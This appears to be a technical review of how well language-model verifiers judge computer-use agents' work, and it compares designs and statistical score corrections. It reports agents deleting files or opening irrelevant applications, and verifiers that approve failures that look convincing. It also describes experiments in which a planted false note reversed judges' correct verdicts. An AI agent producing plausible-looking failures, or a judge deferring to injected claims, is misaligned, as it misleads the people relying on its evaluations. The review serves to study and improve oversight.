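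A model's preference for its own work can't be the main explanation for the result in the first row, because models from other families also accepted many of the same agent's failures, and the verifiers did not see the text in which the agent explained its actions.

When the agent was stronger, the TPR and the false positive rate both rose, so the verifiers were approving a larger share of both successful and failed attempts. Similar results from text tasks suggest why. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had verifiers judge answers from generators of different ability in three domains. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Verifiers missed more of the stronger generators' mistakes because these contained fewer such errors. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier whose TNR dropped from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator improved. A developer who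 measures a verifier once and then keeps improving the agent should therefore expect the false positive rate to rise.

Run length has an effect that is easy to misread. On the desktop tasks, three verifiers (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5) had these average rates:

| Steps in the attempt | Share of attempts | Agent's success rate | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 29% | 54% | 97% | 41% |
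| 11–20 | 19% | 20% | 97% | 49% |
| 21–30 | 11% | 16% | 89% | 63% |
| More than 30 | 42% | 2% | 67% | 89% |
| All | 100% | 22% | 96% | 70% |

Verifiers seem to do better on long runs, even though there is more to check. This is because an agent still working after 30 steps has usually strayed from the task. UI-TARS, for example, repeatedly opened irrelevant applications or deleted files, which a verifier can notice without understanding the task in detail. In a short failed run, the agent has often done something sensible and declared itself finished.

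The published rates imply that runs of more than 30 steps account for about half of all the failures. Without these runs, the overall TNR would be about 50% instead of 70%. The low TPR for long runs is unreliable because it is based on about three successful attempts. On the web tasks, the TNR also rose with length, from 40% for runs of up to five steps to 65% for the longest, although the group sizes printed for those tasks add up to more than the stated total.

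These data don't show how verifiers handle long runs by strong agents, because the long runs by 2025 agents almost always failed.

### Proposed causes

Andrade and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to like agreement, so a model may learn to treat what pleases people as true. The second is that a model can have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve it when the question comes in an unhelpful form.

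There is some indirect evidence for poor retrieval. When asked how a person would normally buy the cheapest deodorant of a certain kind, the model listed sorting by price and checking out, yet it overlooked that these steps were missing when it judged the attempt. Asking for this description before the verifier sees the attempt raised the TNR of every model tested. Giving the verifier a web search tool instead did not help (its TNR was 44%, compared with 47% without the tool), so a lack of facts was probably not the problem.

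The study did not test the effect of training on ratings, which would require comparing the same model's verdicts before and after such training. Some mistakes also have simpler causes. In one task, both the agent and the verifier miscounted the objects in an image.

The outside annotators of CUAVerifierBench also gave plausible work too much credit before they read the verifier's reasoning, so this error is not peculiar to models. Noticing a missing step may be harder than following the steps that are there.

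Experiments with misleading notes complicate the idea that models simply tend to approve. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect the results of an agent's work, then added a one-sentence note falsely saying that an expert had already found the requirements met or unmet. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied and still failed the run. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

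On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. This fits a general tendency to defer to the report better than a fixed preference for approval. But it does not rule out agreement bias, because the experiment counts only verdicts that were correct without the report. A lenient judge's correct rejections would be mostly of obvious failures, and those verdicts are hard to overturn.

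### Newer models can err the other way

The studies from 2026 use different agents, prompts and labels, so none is a direct replication with newer models. But they do show that the tendency to approve depends on the base model and can reverse. Rosset and colleagues replaced the models underlying the WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge with GPT-5.2, but kept their prompts and choice of screenshots. The table gives the results against outcome labels on both parts of CUAVerifierBench, with J calculated from the published rates.

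| Judge and base model | Internal set: FPR | FNR | J | Outside set: FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

With the new model, the WebVoyager judge accepted 10% of failures on the internal set, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of real successes, up from 24%. Its J improved, so the new model separated successes from failures better. WebJudge also became stricter, but its J fell on both sets.

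The accuracies published for the internal set imply a success rate of about 58%. At that rate, the WebVoyager judge overestimated success by about 5 points with GPT-4o but underestimated it by about 21 with GPT-5.2. A developer who upgraded the model and assumed that GPT-4o's error rates still held would correct the judge's estimate in the wrong direction.

The outside set is less informative about false negatives because it has only 17 successes, so the rise from 0.12 to 0.18 is just one more rejected success. The revised labels may also favour judges that run on GPT-5.2, because the verifier whose reasoning influenced the annotators ran on it too.

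Strictness also varies between closely related models. When Rosset and colleagues had several models score the same written criteria, GPT-5.2 accepted the fewest failures, but GPT-5.1 agreed most closely with the human outcome labels.

Other recent judges are similarly cautious. Sun and colleagues' Gemini 3 judge rejected at least a quarter of real successes. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge found only 6.4% of agents' answers fully supported by their records, while a programmatic check passed 20.9%. The judge was stricter than the check but not necessarily wrong, since the check may have been too easy to pass. Specialised models can be even stricter. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

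Better models are also still less accurate than well-made scripts. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge that could request extra screenshots matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 desktop tasks, while a hard-coded checker matched it on 113. These counts don't separate wrong approvals from wrong rejections, but the paper notes that some runs look approximately correct on screen.

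## Building a verifier that rejects more failures

A newer base model can make a verifier stricter, but the WebVoyager judge became stricter partly by rejecting more real successes. A developer can instead change what the verifier does before it reaches a verdict. In self-grounded verification, the model describes the normal way to do a task before it sees the attempt. Microsoft's Universal Verifier breaks the task into written criteria and gathers screenshots for each one. VeriCUA searches the files, databases and interface that the agent left behind, and it can return no verdict.

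The deodorant attempt shows how these designs differ. The agent put the first search result in the cart without comparing prices and never checked out.

### Describing the task before seeing the attempt

Self-grounded verification, which Andrade and colleagues propose, splits the judgement into two model calls. In the first call, the model receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page, and describes how people typically accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives the whole trajectory together with its own description, and judges the attempt:

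k = g( ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, q, τ₀, C) )

r = h( ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, q, τ, C, k) )

P is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text yᵢ, given everything to the right of the bar, so the product is the probability of a whole response. The task is q, the instructions are C, the starting screenshot is τ₀ and the full trajectory is τ. The function g selects one response as the description k, and h turns the second response into a verdict r of 1 or 0. An ordinary verifier uses only the second formula, without k.

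When the prompt included the verifier's own description of a normal deodorant purchase, the verifier rejected the attempt, noting that the agent had not compared any prices.

The model must write the description before it sees the attempt. Andrade and colleagues tested this on the web tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding one change at a time. J is calculated from their rates.

| Version | TPR | TNR | J |
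|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verifier | 90% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Description and verdict in one call | 90% | 49% | 0.39 |
| Separate calls, ordinary verifier's prompt | 85% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Separate calls, special prompt for the description | 84% | 71% | 0.55 |

When the model wrote the description and the verdict in the same call, it tended to describe the task in a way that fitted what the agent had done. Separating the calls accounts for 18 of the 24 points the TNR gained.

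The top row shows the lenient profile and the bottom row the stricter one. On 100 attempts by an agent that succeeds 47% of the time, the self-grounded verifier rejects about 13 more failures and about 3 more successes than the ordinary verifier.

The method made all 14 model configurations in the study reject more failures, raising their TNR by 8 to 25 points. The TPR fell by 1 to 6 points in 13 of them. GPT-5's TNR rose from 78% to 87%, while its TPR fell only from 86% to 85%.

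Some of the lost TPR may come from justified rejections of runs that succeeded by luck. The benchmark's scripts accept an agent that buys the first search result if that product happens to be the cheapest. The self-grounded verifier rejects such a run because the agent never checked the other prices, and this counts as a false negative. Andrade and colleagues don't report how many of the extra rejections are of this kind.

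Others are clearly mistakes. In one task, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest one across both states. A description of how people usually shop can add a condition that the user never set.

The method also can't correct the model's misperceptions. In another task, the agent miscounted the red keys in a picture and posted its comment in the wrong place. The verifier noticed a missing comment but not the miscount or the wrong location.

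Short runs remain difficult to verify. On desktop attempts of up to ten steps, the average TNR of three verifiers rose from 41% to 61%, so they still accepted almost four in ten failures.

The extra call takes little compute because its input is only the task and a screenshot, and a smaller model can write the description. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote it, the TNR was 69% and the TPR 82%. Combining descriptions from Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5 models gave a TNR of 76% and a TPR of 82%, the highest J of the variants tested (0.58), but this takes three extra calls.

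### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues presented the Universal Verifier in April 2026 as an alternative to the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge. The WebVoyager judge gives its verdict from a single prompt containing at most the last 30 screenshots. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and judges from the highest-scoring ones.

Both judges must draw conclusions about the whole task from one large set of images. Rosset and colleagues argue that the decisive screenshot is easy to miss in such a set, especially in a long run. Their verifier examines the evidence for each requirement separately. On the deodorant task it would work roughly as follows:

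1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone. They might be to find products in the right category with "killer" on the packaging (3 points), to establish which is cheapest (4 points), and to take the purchase as far as payment (3 points).
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier keeps the best few for each. The search results would serve as evidence about price, and the cart page as evidence about the purchase.
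3. The model scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the selected screenshots. A difference between the scores may mean that the agent claimed something the screen contradicts.
4. A separate pass looks for lasting changes that the user didn't request, such as a second product in the cart.
5. A final judgement decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
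6. The verifier classifies any errors and reports the step at which each occurred.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = points earned / points available.

If the agent earned 2 of 3 points for finding a matching product, 0 of 4 for establishing the lowest price and 1 of 3 for the purchase, its process score would be 0.3. The researchers count 0.8 or more as a process success. The separate outcome verdict would be no.

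The Universal Verifier also treats stopping just before payment as correct, unless the user has given permission to pay. An agent that found the cheapest deodorant and stopped at the payment page would therefore pass, while a benchmark script that looks for a completed order would fail it.

#### Writing the criteria

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria alone produced about half the improvement in their verifier's kappa. They found several recurring faults in model-written criteria.

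One verifier error is adding requirements that the user never stated. In one task, the user wanted a live music event from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with a score of 5 out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 when these extra requirements were removed.

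Verifiers can also err by penalising the same mistake twice. If an agent picks the wrong deodorant but checks out correctly, it should lose points for the choice and keep the points for checkout. The Universal Verifier therefore judges each step by the information the agent had at the time.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, a user might ask what a window seat costs on a direct flight, if there is one. If there is no direct flight, the verifier excludes the seat-price criterion from both the points earned and the points available.

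In early versions, the model also wrote and scored the criteria in a single call, and it chose criteria that suited what the agent had done. Andrade and colleagues saw the same effect in their one-call version, so evidence from two independent projects supports setting the criteria before the model sees the attempt.

#### Results against human labels

On the 140 internal trajectories, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failures, compared with 45% for the WebVoyager judge and 22% for WebJudge. On the 106 outside trajectories, it accepted 8%, compared with 60% for the WebVoyager judge and 40% for WebJudge. But it also rejected 32% of real successes on the internal set and 31% on the outside set.

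The outside set is the better test because the internal trajectories also guided the design. These figures use the labels that annotators revised after reading the verifier's reasoning. Against the earlier labels, the verifier accepted 5% of failures and rejected 62% of successes. Its false positive rate is therefore low with either set of labels, but it could be rejecting well over a third of successes.

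A verifier's published agreement with human judges can transfer poorly to a new setting. The WebVoyager judge, using GPT-4V, had a reported kappa of 0.70 with human judges on 300 tasks. When Rosset and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o and a different agent, its kappa was 0.31 on the internal set and 0.13 on the outside set.

The paper attributes the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design and not to its base model, GPT-5.2. Its results on the internal set allow a comparison between designs that share a base model:

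| Base model | Design | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager judge | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager judge | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

(The last row comes from a separate run, so it differs slightly from the headline result.)

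With each base model, the Universal Verifier's design separates successes from failures better, which supports the paper's claim. But the near-zero false positive rate also requires a strict base model, since the same design accepted 36% of failures with GPT-4o.

The outside set gives weaker support. The WebVoyager judge running on GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.54 on that set, not far below the Universal Verifier's 0.61, although it accepted 28% of failures compared with the Universal Verifier's 8%.

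The design needs many more model calls. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 calls, including one per screenshot to score its relevance. A smaller model can make those 47 calls, and they can run in parallel, but their number grows with the length of the run.

### Letting an AI agent design the verifier

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. A human expert reached a kappa of about 0.7 on the internal set after 32 experiments over three weeks. Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, could do this work.

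In one trial, they deleted the verifier's prompts but kept its code, and gave the agent their general design principles. The agent repeatedly changed the prompts, ran the verifier on the internal set and measured its agreement with the human labels. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

The agent had to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate, and the system undid any change that broke this rule. Within about a day, kappa levelled off at about 0.55. The paper describes this as 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is 79% of 0.7.

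The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened wording in response to individual errors, while the expert drew more general lessons from similar errors. For example, after seeing the verifier reject many runs over trivial points, the expert told it to separate minor complaints from critical failures. Changes like this produced the largest gains.

In a second trial, the agent started from the expert's finished verifier and raised kappa above the expert's best. It kept four changes and undid six. The most effective change passed the process score to the outcome judgement and required the verifier to name a specific critical problem before rejecting an attempt that had earned at least 95% of the points. Because changes were not allowed to make the verifier accept more failures, improvement had to come mainly from accepting successes it had wrongly rejected.

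Such a rule makes sense when false positives do more harm than false negatives, but it needs a large test set. The process rates in the paper are consistent with a test set containing 34 failures, where one more false positive raises the rate by about 3 points. The system undid two changes because the process false positive rate had reached 5.88%, or 2 of 34 failures. With so few cases, whether the system keeps a change can depend on random variation.

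Random variation affected kappa too. The agent discarded one change because it seemed to lower kappa, then reran the existing version and found that this version's earlier score had been high by chance. The agent later restored the change. Its gain over the expert was measured on the same 140 trajectories it was optimising on, so there is no evidence yet that the gain carries over to new ones.

### Inspecting the machine and abstaining

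Screenshots can't always show whether the agent saved its work. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, can inspect the machine after the attempt ends. It reads files, queries databases, checks settings and takes new screenshots, but it can't change anything.

If VeriCUA had access to the server behind the deodorant shop, it might proceed like this:

1. It looks around the system and finds where the shop stores products and orders.
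2. It turns the instruction into requirements: a new order exists, and it contains the cheapest deodorant in the category with "killer" on the packaging.
3. It queries the order database and finds no new order. A fresh screenshot shows the deodorant still in the cart.
4. These two separate checks contradict the requirement that an order exists, so it returns "fail". It doesn't need to work out which deodorant was cheapest.

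VeriCUA marks a requirement as met only if it finds direct evidence, such as a database record. A claim by the agent, such as "I bought the deodorant", can suggest where to look but doesn't count as proof. To mark a requirement as unmet, the verifier needs two separate checks that contradict it. It accepts an attempt if every mandatory requirement is marked as met, rejects it if any is marked as unmet, and otherwise abstains.

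This rule makes the verifier more likely to reject successful attempts at tasks with many requirements. If it confirmed each met requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept only 77% of successful attempts at a task with five requirements (0.95⁵). Sun and colleagues found that recall fell as the number of mandatory requirements rose.

#### What abstention does to the figures

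The table compares VeriCUA with a visual judge that uses the same Gemini 3 model but receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. Every abstention counts as a rejection in these figures.

| Benchmark | Verifier | FPR | Recall (TPR) | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Visual judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
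| OSWorld (desktop) | Visual judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% |

VeriCUA's false positive rate is about half the visual judge's on both benchmarks. The AndroidWorld difference is uncertain because VeriCUA accepted only three failures and the visual judge only six. The OSWorld evidence is much stronger because, of 201 failures, VeriCUA accepted 28 and the visual judge accepted 56. However, the visual judge is a weak baseline because it isn't given the steps that led to the last screen.

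The rates published for OSWorld fit the following counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 114 | 4 | 42 | 160 |
| Attempt failed | 28 | 136 | 37 | 201 |
| Total | 142 | 140 | 79 | 361 |

If VeriCUA's abstentions count as rejections, 42 successes become false negatives and 37 failures become true negatives, which gives a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of 14%. Among the attempts it decides, recall is 97% and the false positive rate is 17%. So when VeriCUA fails to accept a success, it has usually abstained rather than rejected it.

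Some of VeriCUA's 28 false positives may be correct verdicts. Sun and colleagues found that the benchmark's own checker had wrongly failed about 18 of those attempts. Without them, VeriCUA's false positive rate would be about 5%. Corrected labels might also improve the visual judge's results, so this doesn't show that VeriCUA's lead is larger than it appears.

#### What access to the machine adds

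With only its visual tools, VeriCUA decided 45% of attempts on AndroidWorld and accepted 58% of successes. Adding access to files and databases raised these figures to 82% and 88%, while the number of failures it accepted stayed at three.

In one attempt, a phone agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. The visual judge and a model-written checker both accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. Shi and colleagues also found that verifiers judged better when they could use tools.

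VeriCUA loses most of these advantages when it has only a recording. It can enlarge frames and search the action log, but if that doesn't show whether the agent completed the task, it falls back on the single-call judgement it made before exploring. On recorded WebArena tasks, it fell back 23% of the time.

On OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labelled recordings of attempts, VeriCUA's accuracy was 87.2%. A single-call judge on the same Gemini model reached 87.0% and had a higher average of TPR and TNR (88.2% against 86.3%). VeriCUA did better on the 284 hardest recordings, with 70.4% accuracy against 57.0%. It used roughly 350,000 tokens per recording, about ten times as many as three simpler judges used together. The extra tokens seem hard to justify for ordinary recordings.

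When it works from recordings, VeriCUA also reviews the attempt before writing its requirements, which the other two designs deliberately avoid. Sun and colleagues try to limit the risk by making a requirement mandatory only if the user's instruction justifies it. They did not compare these requirements with ones written from the instruction alone.

### Choosing between strictness and coverage

The designs differ greatly in what they demand of a developer:

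| | Self-grounded verification | Universal Verifier | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Recording of the attempt | Recording with actions, screenshots and final answer | The machine after the attempt, for the main benefit |
| Model calls | Two | 65 in a typical run | Many, along with tens of tool calls |
| Human design work | A short extra prompt | Weeks of testing on labelled attempts | A safe, read-only connection to each platform |

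Self-grounded verification is the obvious method to try first because it needs few resources and has improved the TNR of every model tested. The Universal Verifier suits live websites, where the developer has no access to the server, provided the developer can tolerate rejecting some successful runs. VeriCUA suits test environments that the developer controls.

A stricter verifier isn't always the better choice. If a false positive does c times as much harm as a false negative, extra strictness is worthwhile when

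c × (1 − s) × (fall in FPR) > s × (rise in FNR).

Moving from the lenient to the stricter profile lowers the FPR by 0.24 and raises the FNR by 0.06. If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the stricter profile is better when the agent succeeds on less than 80% of tasks. At a success rate of 90%, it is better only if a false positive is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false negative.

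Choosing the Universal Verifier makes sense only with a stronger preference for strictness. Compared with the WebVoyager judge on the same base model, its FPR on the outside set is 0.20 lower and its FNR 0.13 higher. If false positives and false negatives do equal harm, it is the better choice up to an agent success rate of about 60%. At 90%, it is better only if a false positive does at least about six times as much harm as a false negative. These thresholds are rough because they rest on 17 successes, but the case for a strict verifier weakens as agents improve, unless accepted failures are especially harmful.

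Abstention also lets the developer have people review the undecided attempts. On OSWorld, they would need to check 79 of the 361 attempts. If their judgements matched the reference labels, the share of successes lost would fall from 29% to 2.5%. The false positive rate would stay at 14%, because the reviewers would not see the 28 failures that VeriCUA had accepted.

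## Scoring agents on benchmarks with a model-based verifier

An agent's benchmark score from a verifier is the accepted share, p, which combines the real successes that the verifier recognised with the failures that it missed:

p = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s).

For an agent that succeeds on 47% of its tasks, the lenient verifier gives a score of 0.90 × 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.53, or about 70%, which is 23 points too high. The stricter verifier gives 55%, which is 8 points too high. Andrade and colleagues report slightly larger biases of 26 and 11 points.

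The same formula can be written as

p = FPR + J × s.

An agent that fails every task still scores 53% with the lenient verifier, because that is the verifier's false positive rate. A perfect agent scores 90%, the verifier's true positive rate. All agents' scores therefore fall within a 37-point range, which is the verifier's J.

| True success rate | Score from lenient verifier | Score from stricter verifier |
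|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 29% |
| 22% | 61% | 41% |
| 47% | 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 86% | 79% |
| 100% | 90% | 84% |

Verifier scores are not always too high. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is

s = FPR / (FPR + FNR).

The lenient verifier's score is correct when the agent's true success rate is 84%, and the stricter verifier's when it is 64%. Below that rate the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. A score can be close to the true rate just because the verifier's errors happen to balance. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the lenient verifier's score is 4 points too low and the stricter verifier's is 11 points too low, even though the stricter verifier is better at telling successes from failures.

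### Comparing two agents

Many readers of a benchmark care less about the exact score than about which agent is better. If the verifier has the same error rates on both agents, the false positive rate drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

p_A − p_B = J × (s_A − s_B).

The better agent still scores higher, but a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 3.7 points with the lenient verifier and 5.5 with the stricter one.

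Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose two agents succeed on 47% and 57% of tasks. With perfect labels, the 95% margin of error on the gap shrinks to 10 points, the size of the gap itself, at about 190 attempts per agent. This would take about 620 attempts per agent with the stricter verifier and about 1,120 with the lenient one.

But the verifier's error rates often differ between agents, and then the gap can also widen or reverse. For example, Andrade and colleagues measured the verifier's rates for the strongest agent (s = 0.47, TPR 0.90, FPR 0.53) and a weaker one (s = 0.33, TPR 0.84, FPR 0.37). With these rates, the formula gives scores of 70% and 53%, so a true gap of 14 points appears as 18.

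In that case the errors favoured the better agent, but they could equally favour a worse agent whose failures look convincing. Suppose that agent A succeeds on 50% of tasks and agent B on 40%, but the verifier has the same error rates on A as on the weaker agent above, and the same error rates on B as on the stronger one. A scores 61% and B scores 68%. B would match A's score even if it succeeded on only 20% of tasks.

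*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on exam questions. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, was 4.8 points more accurate on the biology questions than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of a judge running on Mistral Large instead put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3 points behind. The interval accounts only for the effects of sampling, not for the difference in the judge's error rates between the two models.

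### Rescoring three web benchmarks

Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rescore attempts on three web benchmarks and compared its verdicts with those of each benchmark's built-in judge. The agents were Fara-7B and GPT-5, which worked from screenshots with marked page elements. Each agent made almost 600 attempts on WebVoyager and WebTailBench, and just under 300 on Online-Mind2Web.

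| Benchmark | Agent | Built-in judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

All six scores fell when the verifier changed, but by different amounts. GPT-5's lead over Fara-7B grew from 16 points to 33 on WebVoyager and from 30 to 33 on Online-Mind2Web, but shrank from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench. GPT-5 stayed ahead on all three benchmarks.

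The built-in judges were more likely to accept an attempt that the Universal Verifier rejected if the agent was GPT-5 rather than Fara-7B. They accepted 72% of these attempts for GPT-5 and 60% for Fara-7B on WebVoyager, and about 49% against 23% to 25% on the other two benchmarks. GPT-5's failures may be more convincing, as the pairings tested by Andrade and colleagues would suggest. But the Universal Verifier may also reject more of GPT-5's actual successes, in which case some of these disagreements are the Universal Verifier's mistakes.

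The figures in the last column also come from a model, the Universal Verifier, and are probably too low for some agents. Measured against human labels, the verifier has an FNR of about 31% and an FPR of 1% to 8%. At these error rates, its score is too low for any agent that succeeds on more than about 20% of tasks.

GPT-5's result on WebVoyager also suggests that those rates do not apply everywhere. With an FNR of 31%, even a perfect agent would score only about 69%, but GPT-5 scored 71.0%. Either the verifier must accept a larger share of successes on WebVoyager than it did on the human-labelled sets, or the estimate of that share from those sets is too low. All the labelled trajectories came from Fara-7B, so they can't show how the verifier scores GPT-5's trajectories.

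Annotators labelled 106 of Fara-7B's attempts on Online-Mind2Web, and which score is closer to the truth depends on whether their original or revised labels are right. The original labels give a success rate of 27%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 37%, which includes the built-in judge's 32.2% but not the Universal Verifier's 15.8%. The revised labels give 16%, almost the same as the Universal Verifier's score. The built-in judge's score was therefore about 5 points too high if the original labels are right, or twice the true rate if the revised ones are.

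Two verifiers can also give an agent the same score but disagree about which attempts passed. On WebTailBench, the built-in judge accepted 39.6% of Fara-7B's attempts and the Universal Verifier gave a passing process score to the same percentage, but the two disagreed on 24% of attempts. To find out whether one verifier can replace another, a developer has to compare their verdicts on each attempt.

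### Correcting a score with known error rates

If the developer knows the verifier's error rates, the formula for p can be solved for the true success rate:

s = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is J. It corrects the lenient verifier's score of 70.4% to (0.704 + 0.47 − 1) / 0.37, or 47%.

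In practice, the developer estimates TPR and TNR from a labelled sample. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as in p. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the 95% interval as

s ± (1.96 / J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ].

Here n is the number of attempts that only the verifier has judged, m₀ is the number of labelled failures and m₁ is the number of labelled successes. More verdicts reduce only the term with n, so once n is large, the developer can narrow the interval only by labelling more attempts or using a better verifier.

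Dividing by J makes the correction unstable when the verifier is poor. With the lenient verifier, a 5-point error in the developer's estimate of the false positive rate moves the example agent's corrected score by about 7 points. With a J of 0.1, the same error would move it by about 26 points. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge had an estimated J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, and the corrected interval for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

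Suppose a developer has 910 attempts by an agent that succeeds 47% of the time, and people label a random 200 of them. Using those labels to correct the lenient verifier's verdicts on the other 710 gives a margin of error of about ±18 points. The developer could instead ignore the verifier and report the share of successes among the 200 labelled attempts, with a margin of ±7 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. If the verifier has equal TPR and TNR and judges an unlimited number of attempts, J must be above about 0.71, even when the agent succeeds half the time, which is the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test of the same kind.

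The correction removes bias when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.70, using 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones. Except at a few success rates, the intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots they tested. But they estimated the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot, from a random tenth of its comparisons, so this result does not show that error rates estimated on one chatbot apply to another.

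### Combining human labels with machine verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the labelled sample and uses the verifier's verdicts to adjust it. The developer draws a random sample of the agent's attempts for people to label, and the verifier judges both the sample and the remaining attempts. The estimate is

s = (human success rate in the sample) + λ × (p on the other attempts − p in the sample).

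In the basic version, λ is 1. Suppose people accept 49% of the sample, and the verifier accepts 72% of it but only 70% of the other attempts. The sample was apparently slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate drops from 49% to 47%. The verifier's tendency to accept too much affects both of its acceptance rates equally and cancels out.

A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the verifier is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The method doesn't divide by J, so a weak verifier can't make the result unstable.

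*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, even the basic version has a smaller margin of error than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the example of 910 attempts with 200 random labels. The last column is for a hypothetical verifier with a TPR and TNR of 0.95.

| Method | Lenient verifier | Stricter verifier | TPR and TNR of 0.95 |
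|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±18.1 | ±12.4 | ±5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±8.0 | ±7.5 | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±6.5 | ±6.0 | ±4.2 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone with either of the two measured verifiers, and not by much. The lenient verifier's 710 verdicts add as much precision as about 29 more human labels would, and the stricter verifier's add as much as about 62. The hypothetical verifier's verdicts would add as much as about 340. A developer who already has 200 good labels therefore gains little from a verifier unless it is very accurate.

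Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled attempts to be a random sample of the attempts the developer wants to score. If they come from easier tasks, its estimate will be wrong even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. For example, if the agent succeeds on 60% of the labelled attempts but 47% of the others, the basic version with the lenient verifier returns about 55%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still returns 47%, because it uses separate error rates for successes and failures. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation and prefer the correction for this reason.

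### When the error rates come from another agent

The Rogan–Gladen correction would need much less labelling if a developer could estimate the verifier's error rates once and use them for every new agent. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the verifier's verdict depends only on whether the attempt really succeeded. This condition did not hold in the results of Andrade and colleagues, where the same verifier accepted many more failures from a stronger agent.

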